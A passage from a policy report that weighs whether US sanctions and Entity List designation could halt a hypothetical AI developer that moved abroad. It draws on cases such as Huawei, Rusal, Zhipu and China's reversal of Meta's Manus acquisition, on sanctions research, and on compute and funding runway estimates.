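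Another Chinese memory maker, CXMT, suggests how much Jinhua may have lost. CXMT also started in 2016, but BIS did not blacklist it while it was building its first factories, or in December 2024, when BIS blacklisted many other Chinese companies. In the third quarter of 2026, CXMT made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan on revenue of 118.7 billion. City News Service's *Weekend Buzz* calls it China's most valuable publicly traded company. A worldwide memory shortage explains part of that profit, and the two companies differed in other ways, so CXMT's success does not prove that Jinhua would have matched it.

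State money could not save Jinhua because the company could not use it to hire its partner's engineers or buy the American machines. A developer would be in a similar position if BIS listed it while its first foreign data centre was still an empty building. Larkfield is in a better position than Jinhua was because it already has 30,000 working chips in the host state and staff who know how to use them.

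### Huawei

Huawei, a much larger Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, had more time to prepare. BIS listed it in May 2019 but issued temporary licences that allowed some American dealings to continue. Huawei also designed many of its own processors and could keep having them made in Taiwan, because the export rules did not yet cover that arrangement. BIS extended the rules to cover it with a new foreign direct product rule in 2020, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, 16 months after the listing.

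| Year | Huawei's revenue (billion yuan) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | BIS lists Huawei in May |
| 2020 | 891.4 | Supply of chips from Taiwan ends in September |
| 2021 | 636.8 | First full year without those chips, and without its Honor phone brand |
| 2022 | 642.3 | Phone shipments fall to 28.1 million |
| 2023 | 704.2 | Huawei launches a phone with an advanced processor made in China |
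| 2024 | 862.1 | Phone sales recover |
| 2025 | 880.9 | Demand for AI computing grows |

Huawei used those 16 months to stockpile chips. *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off* (Barrett, 2021) reports that the stockpile did not protect the company's phone business, although total revenue still rose 3.8 percent in 2020. In 2021, revenue fell 29 percent and the consumer business, which includes phones, shrank by half (TechNode, 2022). Sales of network equipment to telecoms companies fell only 7 percent. Huawei shipped more than 240 million phones in 2019, according to the South China Morning Post, and 28.1 million in 2022, a fall of almost 90 percent.

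These figures overstate the restrictions' effect on customer demand, because Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. They also make 2021 look better than it was. Net profit rose 76 percent that year, but *Huawei Logs First Annual Revenue Drop* (Li, 2022) attributes the rise to asset sales as well as greater efficiency.

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor made by SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker also on the Entity List. Huawei still had some foreign help. SMIC used American and European machines, and in 2024 researchers who took apart one of Huawei's AI processors found a TSMC component that had apparently reached Huawei through another Chinese company. Huawei has also spent heavily on replacing what it lost. Huawei (2026) reports that it spent 192.3 billion yuan, or 21.8 percent of its revenue, on research and development in 2025. Nikkei Asia's *Huawei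 revenues nearly back to pre-US-clampdown level amid AI boom* attributes much of the year's growth to demand for AI computing.

By 2026 Huawei was again the largest seller of phones in China, with 23 percent of the market in the second quarter. Yicai's *Huawei's First-Half Profit Falls by Over a Third on Record R&D Spending* (2026) reports that the company had designed 381 chip models in six years and had other firms mass-produce them. Revenue grew 9.6 percent in the first half of the year, but net profit fell 36 percent, partly because of record research spending and partly because memory chips had become expensive. An industry observer quoted by Yicai thought that clever design could not fully replace the best chipmaking machines, which Huawei still cannot get.

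Huawei also became a major supplier of AI chips. It shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, against Nvidia's 678,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44 percent in a year, largely because of American export controls. In September Huawei said its next AI chip was nine months ahead of schedule and would be ready in early 2027, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

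Huawei recovered because it had a huge domestic market, an existing chip-design division, a government that wanted it to succeed, and other businesses that kept bringing in money while its phone sales collapsed. Even so, after losing its Taiwanese supply, it took about three years to put an advanced Chinese-made processor in a phone and five to regain most of its revenue. An AI developer that moved abroad would probably have none of these advantages except, perhaps, a friendly government. But it might benefit from Huawei's success, because it could now try to buy Chinese AI chips that did not exist in 2019, if it accepted the legal risks that BIS attaches to using them.

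### Rusal

Rusal was Russia's main aluminium producer and made about 6 percent of the world's supply. On 6 April 2018, OFAC listed the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and blocked Rusal because he owned it. OFAC also blocked Rusal's parent company, En+, and the power company EuroSibEnergo. Rusal's Hong Kong shares lost half their value on the next trading day.

The London Metal Exchange suspended Rusal's metal, and buyers elsewhere looked for other suppliers. The exchange's aluminium price rose from about $2,000 a tonne before the listing to more than $2,700 on 19 April, its highest level in almost seven years. European governments warned that factories could close, because a Rusal refinery in Ireland supplied smelters across Europe. On 23 April the Treasury gave customers several more months to wind down their dealings with Rusal and said the company could escape the sanctions if Deripaska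 gave up control. The aluminium price fell sharply that day.

OFAC kept extending the licences while the companies negotiated. *OFAC Announces Intent to Terminate Sanctions* says the licences blunted the sanctions. Rusal's 2018 revenue was slightly above the previous year's because of the licences and the higher aluminium price. Willkie's *OFAC extends time for RUSAL and others* (2019) explains that the last extensions gave the companies time to change their governance and transfer shares away from blocked people.

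The companies agreed to what OFAC called "Terms of Removal". Deripaska cut his stake in En+ from 70 percent to 44.95 percent, below the threshold of OFAC's 50 percent rule. This was not enough on its own, because OFAC had also accused him of controlling the companies. Davis Polk describes a binding commitment to end that control. En+ had to appoint a board with a majority of independent directors, and Deripaska could vote no more than 35 percent of the shares. OFAC removed all three companies from its list on 27 January 2019, less than ten months after adding them, but kept Deripaska on it. En+ Group (2019) confirmed that the removal depended on meeting these conditions. Reed Smith (2019) reports that the London Metal Exchange lifted its suspension after the removal.

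Congress nearly stopped the deal. The House of Representatives voted 362 to 53 to keep the sanctions, and 57 senators agreed, three short of the 60 needed. Congress can therefore try to block an agreement with OFAC even after a company has accepted all of OFAC's terms.

Rusal was removed from the sanctions list because the sanctions hurt buyers in friendly countries within days, and because OFAC objected to one man, who could give up his shares. Larkfield would have a similar option if officials objected to its ownership, for example to a foreign investor with military connections. Changing shareholders would not resolve an objection to the training itself. But if hospitals or banks in allied countries had come to rely on Larkfield's models, their governments might press Washington for licences, as European governments did for Rusal.

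### NSO Group

NSO Group is an Israeli company whose Pegasus software lets a government secretly read the contents of a phone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put NSO on the Entity List in November 2021 because, according to the bureau's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), the company had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against journalists, activists and others. The listing did not ban anyone from buying Pegasus.

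NSO's finances soon got worse. Bloomberg Law's *Israeli Spyware Firm NSO Seen at Risk of Default as Sales Drop* (2021) reported that on 22 November the credit rating agency Moody's cut the company's rating to eight levels below investment grade and warned that it might default on about $500 million of debt. The price of one of NSO's loans fell from 70 cents on the dollar in November to about 50 cents by mid-December, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). By then NSO was considering a sale to American funds that might close the Pegasus business.

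NSO was already weak when BIS listed it. Globes' *Moody's* reports that the company had only $29 million in free cash in June 2021, five months before the listing, even after using up its bank credit. It was also fighting accusations that its customers had used its tools to spy on dissidents, and in the month of the listing Israel cut the number of countries to which companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. The listing therefore doesn't fully explain NSO's decline, though it made a rescue harder. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped a plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. That August, NSO dismissed about 100 of its 700 employees and its chief executive stepped down.

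NSO survived. Its lenders took over the holding company, and one of NSO's founders regained control in 2023. An American investment group led by the film producer Robert Simonds bought NSO in October 2025, reportedly for tens of millions of dollars. Investors had valued it at $1 billion six years earlier. NSO was still on the Entity List when the new owners took over, and they brought in a former American ambassador to Israel as executive chairman, apparently to improve relations with Washington.

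NSO resembles a departed developer more than a maker of phones or aluminium does. It sold software from a country friendly to the United States, and its product kept running after the listing. Its experience suggests that the Entity List can do lasting harm by frightening lenders and buyers, even without cutting off any essential part. Larkfield spends far more than it earns and would depend on new investors even more than NSO did. But it might persuade them more easily, because NSO had a spying scandal as well as a listing, and some investors might take a developer's defiance of a halt order as a sign that its model is valuable.

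### Sugon and Nettrix

BIS added Sugon, a Chinese maker of supercomputers and servers, to the Entity List in June 2019, saying that China's military used Sugon's machines. Within about a year, several former Sugon executives had started a server company called Nettrix. The *New York Times* reported in August 2024 that Nettrix had become one of China's largest makers of AI servers and had formed commercial ties with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. American suppliers could deal with Nettrix because BIS had listed Sugon, not its former employees.

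BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, in the same round as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The new company had lawful access to American components for almost five years before that. Even the affiliates rule would probably not have covered it sooner, because managers can take their knowledge to a new firm in which their old employer owns no stake.

Sugon's revenue rose from about 9.5 billion yuan in 2019 to more than 14 billion in 2023. It had Chinese government customers, and it could use processors from Hygon, a Chinese company in which it was the largest shareholder. Hygon was also blacklisted, but it had already obtained chip designs from the American company AMD through a joint venture, and it kept developing them.

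Huawei's sale of Honor followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. A group of dealers and a company backed by the city of Shenzhen bought the brand in November 2020. By January 2021 Honor had signed agreements with American suppliers, including Qualcomm. Republican members of Congress asked for Honor to be listed too, but BIS did not list it, so Honor, which Huawei could no longer supply with chips, became a successful competitor to Huawei.

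If OFAC or BIS named only the parent company, forty researchers could leave Larkfield and start another laboratory under a new name, perhaps with the same investors. In one respect this would be harder for them than it was for the Sugon executives who founded Nettrix. Those executives could buy ordinary server parts from many dealers, but a new laboratory would need tens of thousands of advanced chips or a large cloud contract, and American officials would be looking for that kind of buyer. The new laboratory would also be easier to connect to Larkfield if it took Larkfield's model weights than if it took only people.

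### Zhipu

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, trains large language models, and its products are the most similar to Larkfield's. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019. BIS added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

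Zhipu had no trouble raising money. In March 2025, state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu committed 1.8 billion yuan, about $250 million. Two state investors in Shanghai promised another 1 billion yuan in July. In January 2026, Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong and raised HK$4.35 billion, or about $560 million. It needed the money, since it had lost nearly 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of just over 300 million.

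Zhipu also kept releasing models. In July 2025, six months after the listing, it published the 355 billion weights of its model GLM-4.5. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, told CNBC that the model could run on eight of Nvidia's H20 chips and that Zhipu did not need to buy more chips for the time being. In January 2026 it released an image model trained entirely on Huawei chips, and in February it published GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights. Several Chinese chipmakers had their hardware ready to run GLM-5 when it came out.

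Zhipu kept operating because its existing chips still worked, it could rent others, and Chinese chips were becoming good enough for part of its work. Its investors and most of its customers were in China, where nobody had to avoid it. The listing may still have slowed it down, but nobody knows what Zhipu would have built with unrestricted access to American chips. In January 2026 Zhipu limited new subscriptions to its coding service because it was short of computing power, although companies that BIS had never listed had the same problem.

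Zhipu's product closely resembles Larkfield's, but the companies differ in most other ways. Zhipu operated in its home country, where the government wanted it to compete with American companies. Larkfield would lose its American investors and have to find new ones abroad, and many of its employees would be US persons. Zhipu also faced only an export listing. If OFAC had blocked it instead, foreign investors would have found it very hard to buy its shares in Hong Kong, because banks that depend on dollars handle most large share sales there.

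### Studies of many companies

Well-known cases can mislead because newspapers follow companies that collapse or recover dramatically. Economists have compared larger groups of sanctioned companies with similar unsanctioned ones.

*The sword and the shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2019) found that Russian companies that the United States and the EU sanctioned from 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, lost revenue, assets and employees relative to their peers. The losses were greater in industries that depended on Western services. In a presentation of the research under the same title, Ahn puts the losses at about a quarter of operating revenue, half of asset values and a third of employment. These were mostly financial sanctions, so they resemble a freeze of Larkfield's assets more than an Entity List designation.

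The "shield" in the title is the help that the target's government gives to companies it considers strategic, which did better under sanctions than the others. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reviews a later study by Nigmatulina, which found that targeted Russian companies imported less but increased their revenue and capital, apparently because the state compensated them with subsidies, contracts and loans. Other studies found small or brief effects. The disagreement matters for a developer that moves abroad, because a shield requires a government with enough money and enough interest in the company, and Larkfield would be expensive for a small host state to protect.

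Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, provide the best available estimate of how the Entity List affects companies. They matched the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list against a commercial database of company accounts and found 149 with enough data for 2012 to 2024. They compared how each company's accounts changed after its listing with changes at companies that BIS had not listed, or had not yet listed. They gave more weight to the comparison companies that had looked similar beforehand.

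On average, over the five years after listing, revenue was an estimated 58 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33 percent lower and total assets 36 percent lower. The effects grew with time. Revenue was 35 percent lower after one year and 82 percent lower after five, although the five-year figure is based only on companies that BIS had listed before 2020. The study found no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can meet its long-term debts.

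The paper concludes that listing makes Chinese companies smaller but does not, on average, drive them out of business. The evidence on closures is weak, as the paper partly acknowledges. It included a listed company only if there were at least three years of data after the listing, so a company that closed sooner would be missing. The size of the revenue loss is also uncertain. If customers moved from listed companies to unlisted competitors, which the paper considers possible, the competitors' gains would make the gap between the two groups larger than the loss itself. The average also hides large differences between companies. For example, Sugon's sales grew while the typical listed company's fell.

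These companies lost sales even though an Entity List designation restricts only what they can buy. The paper suggests that products got worse without American parts, that customers saw the listing as a warning, or that the companies could not fill their orders. The second explanation would apply to Larkfield from the first day. The effect grew slowly, which suggests that an export listing by itself mostly weakens a company over years, unless it cuts off something the company cannot replace, as it did at Jinhua.

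Export controls affect suppliers too. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to controls. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers and struggled to replace them. An earlier version of the research, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found that the suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. Affected suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment fell. Albertson and colleagues add that the Chinese companies found new suppliers in China and in third countries, which made up for the loss of the American ones.

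The American cloud companies that serve Larkfield would bear the same cost. They would lose the rent on 70,000 chips, but demand for AI computing is so strong that they could probably find new customers sooner than the suppliers in that study did. The broader costs of export controls are likely to get more attention as the controls spread. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

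### Do restrictions make the target innovate?

A company that cannot buy a product has a reason to invent its own. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether companies do so, using a 2007 rule that restricted US sales to China of goods that could help the Chinese military. Officials had planned to control 77 product categories but removed 18 after public comments and a review. The paper therefore compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with those that had imported only products from the 18 dropped categories.

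The restriction cut the affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States by almost 90 percent. The companies did not fully replace these goods from other countries, and imports from all sources fell by 55 percent. But the companies also raised their research spending by 49 percent and filed 41 percent more patent applications. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the restricted products. The effects appeared quickly and grew over the following years.

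Albertson and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 and 2025 that found more research, patents or innovation at companies on the Entity List. This is compatible with the finding that listed companies shrink, because a company with falling sales can still assign its remaining engineers to develop replacements for restricted imports. Patents are an imperfect measure of technical progress, because China has long rewarded companies for filing them, and a patent for a chip component does not mean that anyone can manufacture it cheaply.

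The increase in innovation was concentrated in privately owned companies, which suggests that it did not come simply from state companies following orders. It depended on China having many engineers and suppliers who could take up the work, so replacing Nvidia would be harder in France or Singapore. Larkfield would more plausibly respond by finding more efficient ways to train on the chips it had. Its researchers would already know how to do that, whereas designing and manufacturing a processor would be new to them.

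### How often sanctions achieve their aim

A company can lose half its revenue without giving the sanctioning government what it wants. The largest effort to measure how often sanctions succeed, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, covers countries rather than companies. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott first published it in 1985 and later extended it with Barbara Oegg. It scores each case from one to four on two measures: how far the sanctioning government got its way, and how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to nine or more. By that test, sanctions succeeded in about 34 percent of the 204 episodes in the 2007 edition.

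The political scientist Robert Pape had attacked an earlier edition in 1997. It counted 40 successes among 115 cases, and Pape accepted only five of them. He argued that the direct or indirect use of force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that the target had not made the claimed concession in eight, that six were trade disputes rather than attempts to change a government's political behaviour, and that three were impossible to judge. By his count, sanctions had succeeded in less than 5 percent of cases.

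Much of the disagreement is about how much of an outcome to attribute to sanctions. Elliott replied that Pape required sanctions to succeed alone, although governments normally combine them with threats and diplomacy. Pape's standard is better for judging whether sanctions can replace force, while that of Hufbauer and his colleagues is more useful to a government deciding whether to add sanctions to other measures. Both leave out cases in which a threat alone was enough, and sanctions may be most effective in those cases. The data would therefore omit a developer that never leaves because it fears the SDN List.

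Neither success rate can serve as a probability for Larkfield, because a government can tax its citizens, suppress complaints and hold out for decades, while a company has to pay its staff every month and can lose them to a competitor. ZTE gave in within eight weeks. The 2007 edition's finding that sanctions work more often when they demand less probably still applies to companies. Sanctions succeeded in about half the cases where the aim was a modest change of policy, and in only about 30 percent where it was a major one. ZTE had to pay a fine and replace its board, which was a modest demand compared with ordering an AI developer to stop training, the main thing it does.

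## China's intervention against Manus after its move to Singapore

The Chinese government demanded less of Manus than a halt order would require of a developer. It ordered the company to undo a sale, and achieved this about four months later without freezing a foreign bank account.

### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a Chinese lawyer's analysis of the case, engineers at the Beijing company Butterfly Effect Technology built the early version. The founders set up a Singapore company in 2023 and released Manus in March 2025. That spring they raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

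Manus's American funding was one reason for it to leave China. US Treasury rules have restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025) reported that the Treasury was reviewing Benchmark's stake in Manus. Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) says the company also wanted to use American models such as Claude. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. Only 40 of its 120 employees, all core engineers, moved with it, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university.

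On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that the American company Meta was buying it. The companies never published a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. By then Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Manus would end its remaining services and operations in China.

Chinese officials responded to Meta's acquisition of Manus within days. On 8 January 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the ministry would examine whether the deal complied with the laws on export control, technology trade and overseas investment, according to China Daily. Officials had already begun asking whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore, according to a Financial Times report cited in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*.

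In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders to Beijing. Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, both lived in Singapore but went. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) says officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. They could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance rather than a formal ban, and the Commerce Ministry said it was not aware of one. The restriction seems to have kept Xiao in China until at least mid-August.

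On 27 April the NDRC announced that the office reviewing foreign investment for security risks had prohibited "foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026).

### The legal ground

China's decision to undo Meta's acquisition of Manus is one sentence long and gives no reasons. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) infers from the issuing office that officials relied on China's 2021 rules for reviewing foreign investment, which they had never before used to undo a completed deal. The parties could not appeal, because Chinese law makes such decisions final.

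Chinese officials never explained why an American company buying a Singaporean one counts as foreign investment in China. The Chinese statute covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", and the decision refers to a "project" rather than a particular company. Chambers suggests that officials treated the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous business, so that Meta was indirectly investing in China.

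Export control would have been a weaker tool. O'Melveny points out that China's rules on exporting technology and data do not let officials reverse a change of ownership. The export list in force at the time also covered AI interaction technology only if it was designed specifically for Chinese or China's minority languages, and public evidence does not show that Manus's technology fell under it. The Commerce Ministry had said it would examine export control, but it never announced a finding that Manus had broken the export rules. China reversed the sale without publicly ruling that the move to Singapore was illegal.

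### Undoing the sale

Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law, but began to unwind it. Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove Manus's data and technology from Meta's systems, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. Benchmark and the other investors had already received their money. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back.

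In August the Chinese technology company Tencent was negotiating to become Manus's largest shareholder. It planned to join earlier investors and Manus's managers in buying the company from Meta for at least what Meta had paid, according to Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. Manus told some customers in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete the data they had created since the sale, but that they could back it up first and restore it two days later.

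Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again, with its founders still in charge. No order could undo whatever Meta's engineers had learned about the product in the meantime. In October, Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by two Chinese investment firms. Earlier press reports had put its value at $4 billion, twice Meta's purchase price, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*.

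### Why everyone complied

The parties probably obeyed because they had other things to lose, not because of the formal penalties. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) mentions "credit-related sanctions" for companies that defy a decision, which would hardly deter Meta.

The founders were in Beijing and wanted to go home to Singapore. Tencent and two other early investors, HSG and ZhenFund, depend heavily on business in China, so they had strong reason to cooperate. Meta's social networks are blocked there, but it received about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, roughly nine times the reported price of Manus. Beijing is not reported to have threatened this revenue, but Meta could see that it was at risk.

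Access to the Chinese market was probably more useful as a reward than as a threat, because Manus had already given up that market. Now Finance reported that regulators told the company its operations would not be affected once it had separated from Meta. In September it began hiring a team to build products for China, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

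The travel restriction was the harshest of these pressures, but it may not have been necessary, because Meta and the Chinese investors could have reversed the sale themselves even if Xiao and Ji had stayed in Singapore.

### What the United States could do in the same position

American officials would find it much harder to hold the founders. They cannot lawfully keep a citizen in the country by calling a meeting and advising against travel. They would normally need a criminal case and a judge willing to order detention or require the founders to surrender their passports as a condition of bail.

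If Larkfield's founders were already in the host state, the State Department could revoke their passports. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), a case about a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff from abroad. But revoking a passport mainly prevents further travel, so it could leave the founders where they wanted to be. A federal court can also summon an American abroad to testify and fine one who refuses. The ban on working for a blocked company would probably have more effect than either measure, since it would apply to all 900 of Larkfield's US-person employees.

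The United States can also reverse a sale. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and the President can undo them years later. In August 2020 the President ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business, nearly three years after ByteDance had bought Musical.ly, the app that business grew out of.

CFIUS would be less useful once Larkfield had left. If a French company bought Larkfield's foreign parent, the committee would have authority only over any business that remained in the United States. It might also have no authority over the original move, because its rules generally do not treat a foreign company as a foreign buyer if Americans own most of it. An unexplained order would also be vulnerable in court. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government should have shown Ralls,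 a Chinese-owned company, the unclassified evidence against it before making it give up its American wind farms.

The United States could put more **pressure on money and suppliers** than China could. Most of Larkfield's money and chips are still within American reach, whereas Manus had already dismantled most of its Chinese business. The United States could also threaten to shut Larkfield out of the American market, which would hurt an AI company more than losing China hurt Manus. However, the Treasury rules that worried Manus's investors apply only to China and other "countries of concern", so they would not stop an American fund from investing in a developer that had moved to France.

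### Stopping a sale and stopping development

China did not try to stop Manus from building its product. Work in Singapore continued while the founders were stuck in China, according to Quartz (2026). Within weeks of leaving Meta, the company released Manus 2.0 and Cue, an app for making personal agents. It did not have to move back to China, and it stores its data in the United States and Singapore. This is consistent with the title of an earlier commentary by the Chinese media account Yuyuan Tantian, *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad*.

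A sale is easier to stop than development because it needs a buyer, and this buyer had a lot to lose in China. Officials can also check fairly easily whether the shares have been transferred again. To stop development, they would have had to make dozens of engineers in another country stop working and then verify that none had secretly resumed. Detaining the founders would not have been enough, since the engineers managed without them for months.

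Obeying also harmed the founders less than a halt order would, because they lost a sale but kept their company, which investors soon valued more highly. The Manus case is therefore good evidence that a home state can block the sale of a company that has moved abroad, but it provides little evidence about whether the state could make that company stop training a model.

### New controls on leaving

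China has since made it harder for AI companies to move abroad as Manus did. New State Council rules on overseas investment took effect on 1 July 2026. Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* explains that the new rules extend the technology export rules to technology that a company transfers as part of an investment abroad.

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry went further and proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Developers would need a licence to export the weights or source code of a model that crossed any of three thresholds, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

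- at least 10^26 computational operations in training, the same figure as in the American control on weights that BIS dropped;
- at least two trillion weights;
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage.

By 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have crossed the first threshold, but four had crossed the second. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, although a company using its own foreign servers might get a licence automatically. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that letting foreigners use a model through an online interface would not count. The Chinese draft is narrower on that point than the American order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June. The draft also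 exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish their weights before the rules become final.

The controls were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026). The duty applies when a foreign entity comes to own or control such technology. ChinaTalk says this "effectively codifies the Manus case", although Manus used other developers' models and might not have owned anything on the list.

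Officials have also told AI companies to ask permission before raising Western money, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* quotes an NDRC spokesman as saying the government had "never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment". Both can be true, because requiring permission is not a ban. The securities regulator has tightened its treatment of Chinese companies that list through offshore parents, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026).

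### How founders responded

Many Chinese startups had incorporated in Singapore and elsewhere to stay out of the US-China rivalry, and *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* calls the decision a blow to that strategy. Some companies took the decision as a warning, and Hindustan Times says some prominent AI companies moved their holding companies from places like the Cayman Islands to mainland China, presumably to win approval to list their shares there.

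Others still leave, but earlier and more discreetly. Some founders now arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea, giving up Chinese state grants to build outside China from the start. More companies also have both Chinese and foreign founders. One Singapore company that makes text-recognition software has Chinese and Singaporean managers, and contractors in Chengdu do most of the engineering. Its managers think it would be worth 10 to 15 times as much in America as in China.

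The restrictions seem to be driving some people away. In interviews, several recent arrivals in Singapore said they would not go back to China because of reports that it had extended its travel limits on AI researchers and executives to their relatives. The interviewees had already left, so their accounts cannot show how many others stayed because of what happened to Manus. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, explains that Beijing worries about founders and engineers because they take knowledge abroad.

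An American crackdown could have a similar effect on small startups, whose founders can leave before they have any chips, weights or large bank balances for the government to target. Larkfield could not have left that early, because it needed years of American capital and computing before it had a model worth halting.

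## Would designation stop the AI project?

A designation of Larkfield would have to end the training itself, whereas Manus and Meta had to undo a sale to satisfy Beijing. Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, in *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?*, describe two ways sanctions can succeed. The target can give in, or it can lose the means to carry on, whatever it decides. Their example of the second is Iraq, where, on one account, sanctions cut Saddam Hussein's revenue and imports so much that he could not have rebuilt his banned weapons programmes even if he had wanted to.

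The argument that designation would leave Larkfield unable to carry on has five premises:

1. The developer depends on chips, cloud services, money, customers and staff within American reach.
2. The cutoff works before the dangerous work is finished.
3. Hosts and banks comply.
4. The developer cannot find substitutes for what it loses.
5. Its response does not make matters worse.

These premises are not independent. A host state that wanted to protect Larkfield could lend it money, tell a local data centre to keep serving it and help it find more chips. Compliance would then fail just as substitutes appeared, so multiplying five separate probabilities would be misleading.

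### What lies within American reach

Dependence is easiest to measure for computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It puts Google's share alone at about a quarter and Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent.

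The distribution by location is similar. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. The 5 percent figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, while the 10 percent figure counts chips by the country they are in and includes those China makes itself.

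Europe has little computing power to offer a developer that arrives without its own. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) finds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. It also reports that the Gulf states are using energy and capital to attract developers.

Larkfield rents 70 percent of its chips from American companies, so it depends on them less than some real developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, mostly from American clouds. If a developer like that moved abroad, the premise that it depends on American companies would almost certainly be true on the day it left.

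Designation is less certain to stop the project if the developer has prepared. A company that expected a halt order could spend two years buying its own chips abroad, moving its deposits and hiring foreigners. This would be expensive, and few developers could do it unnoticed. But the figures on ownership describe the whole market, not what one determined company could arrange.

Losing staff and customers would affect the project on a different timescale. Larkfield would keep 600 employees after a freeze, probably enough to look after a training run that was already under way. Losing the other 900 would do more damage to the next model, which would still have to be designed. Losing customers would hurt Larkfield less than it would hurt a developer that depended on sales, because Larkfield is living on its savings.

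### The race between the freeze and the training run

Suppose Larkfield plans a training run that would take 90 days on all 100,000 of its chips. The run needs 9 million chip-days (100,000 chips times 90 days). If a freeze removes the 70,000 rented chips before the run starts, the remaining 30,000 would need 300 days, or about ten months.

Larkfield would probably run out of money before it finished the run. Finishing would take ten months and cost $5 billion at its usual $500 million a month. Its $3 billion outside US banks would last only six months. If it could use only the $1 billion in its local bank, which would last two months, the host state or another backer would have to supply about $4 billion.

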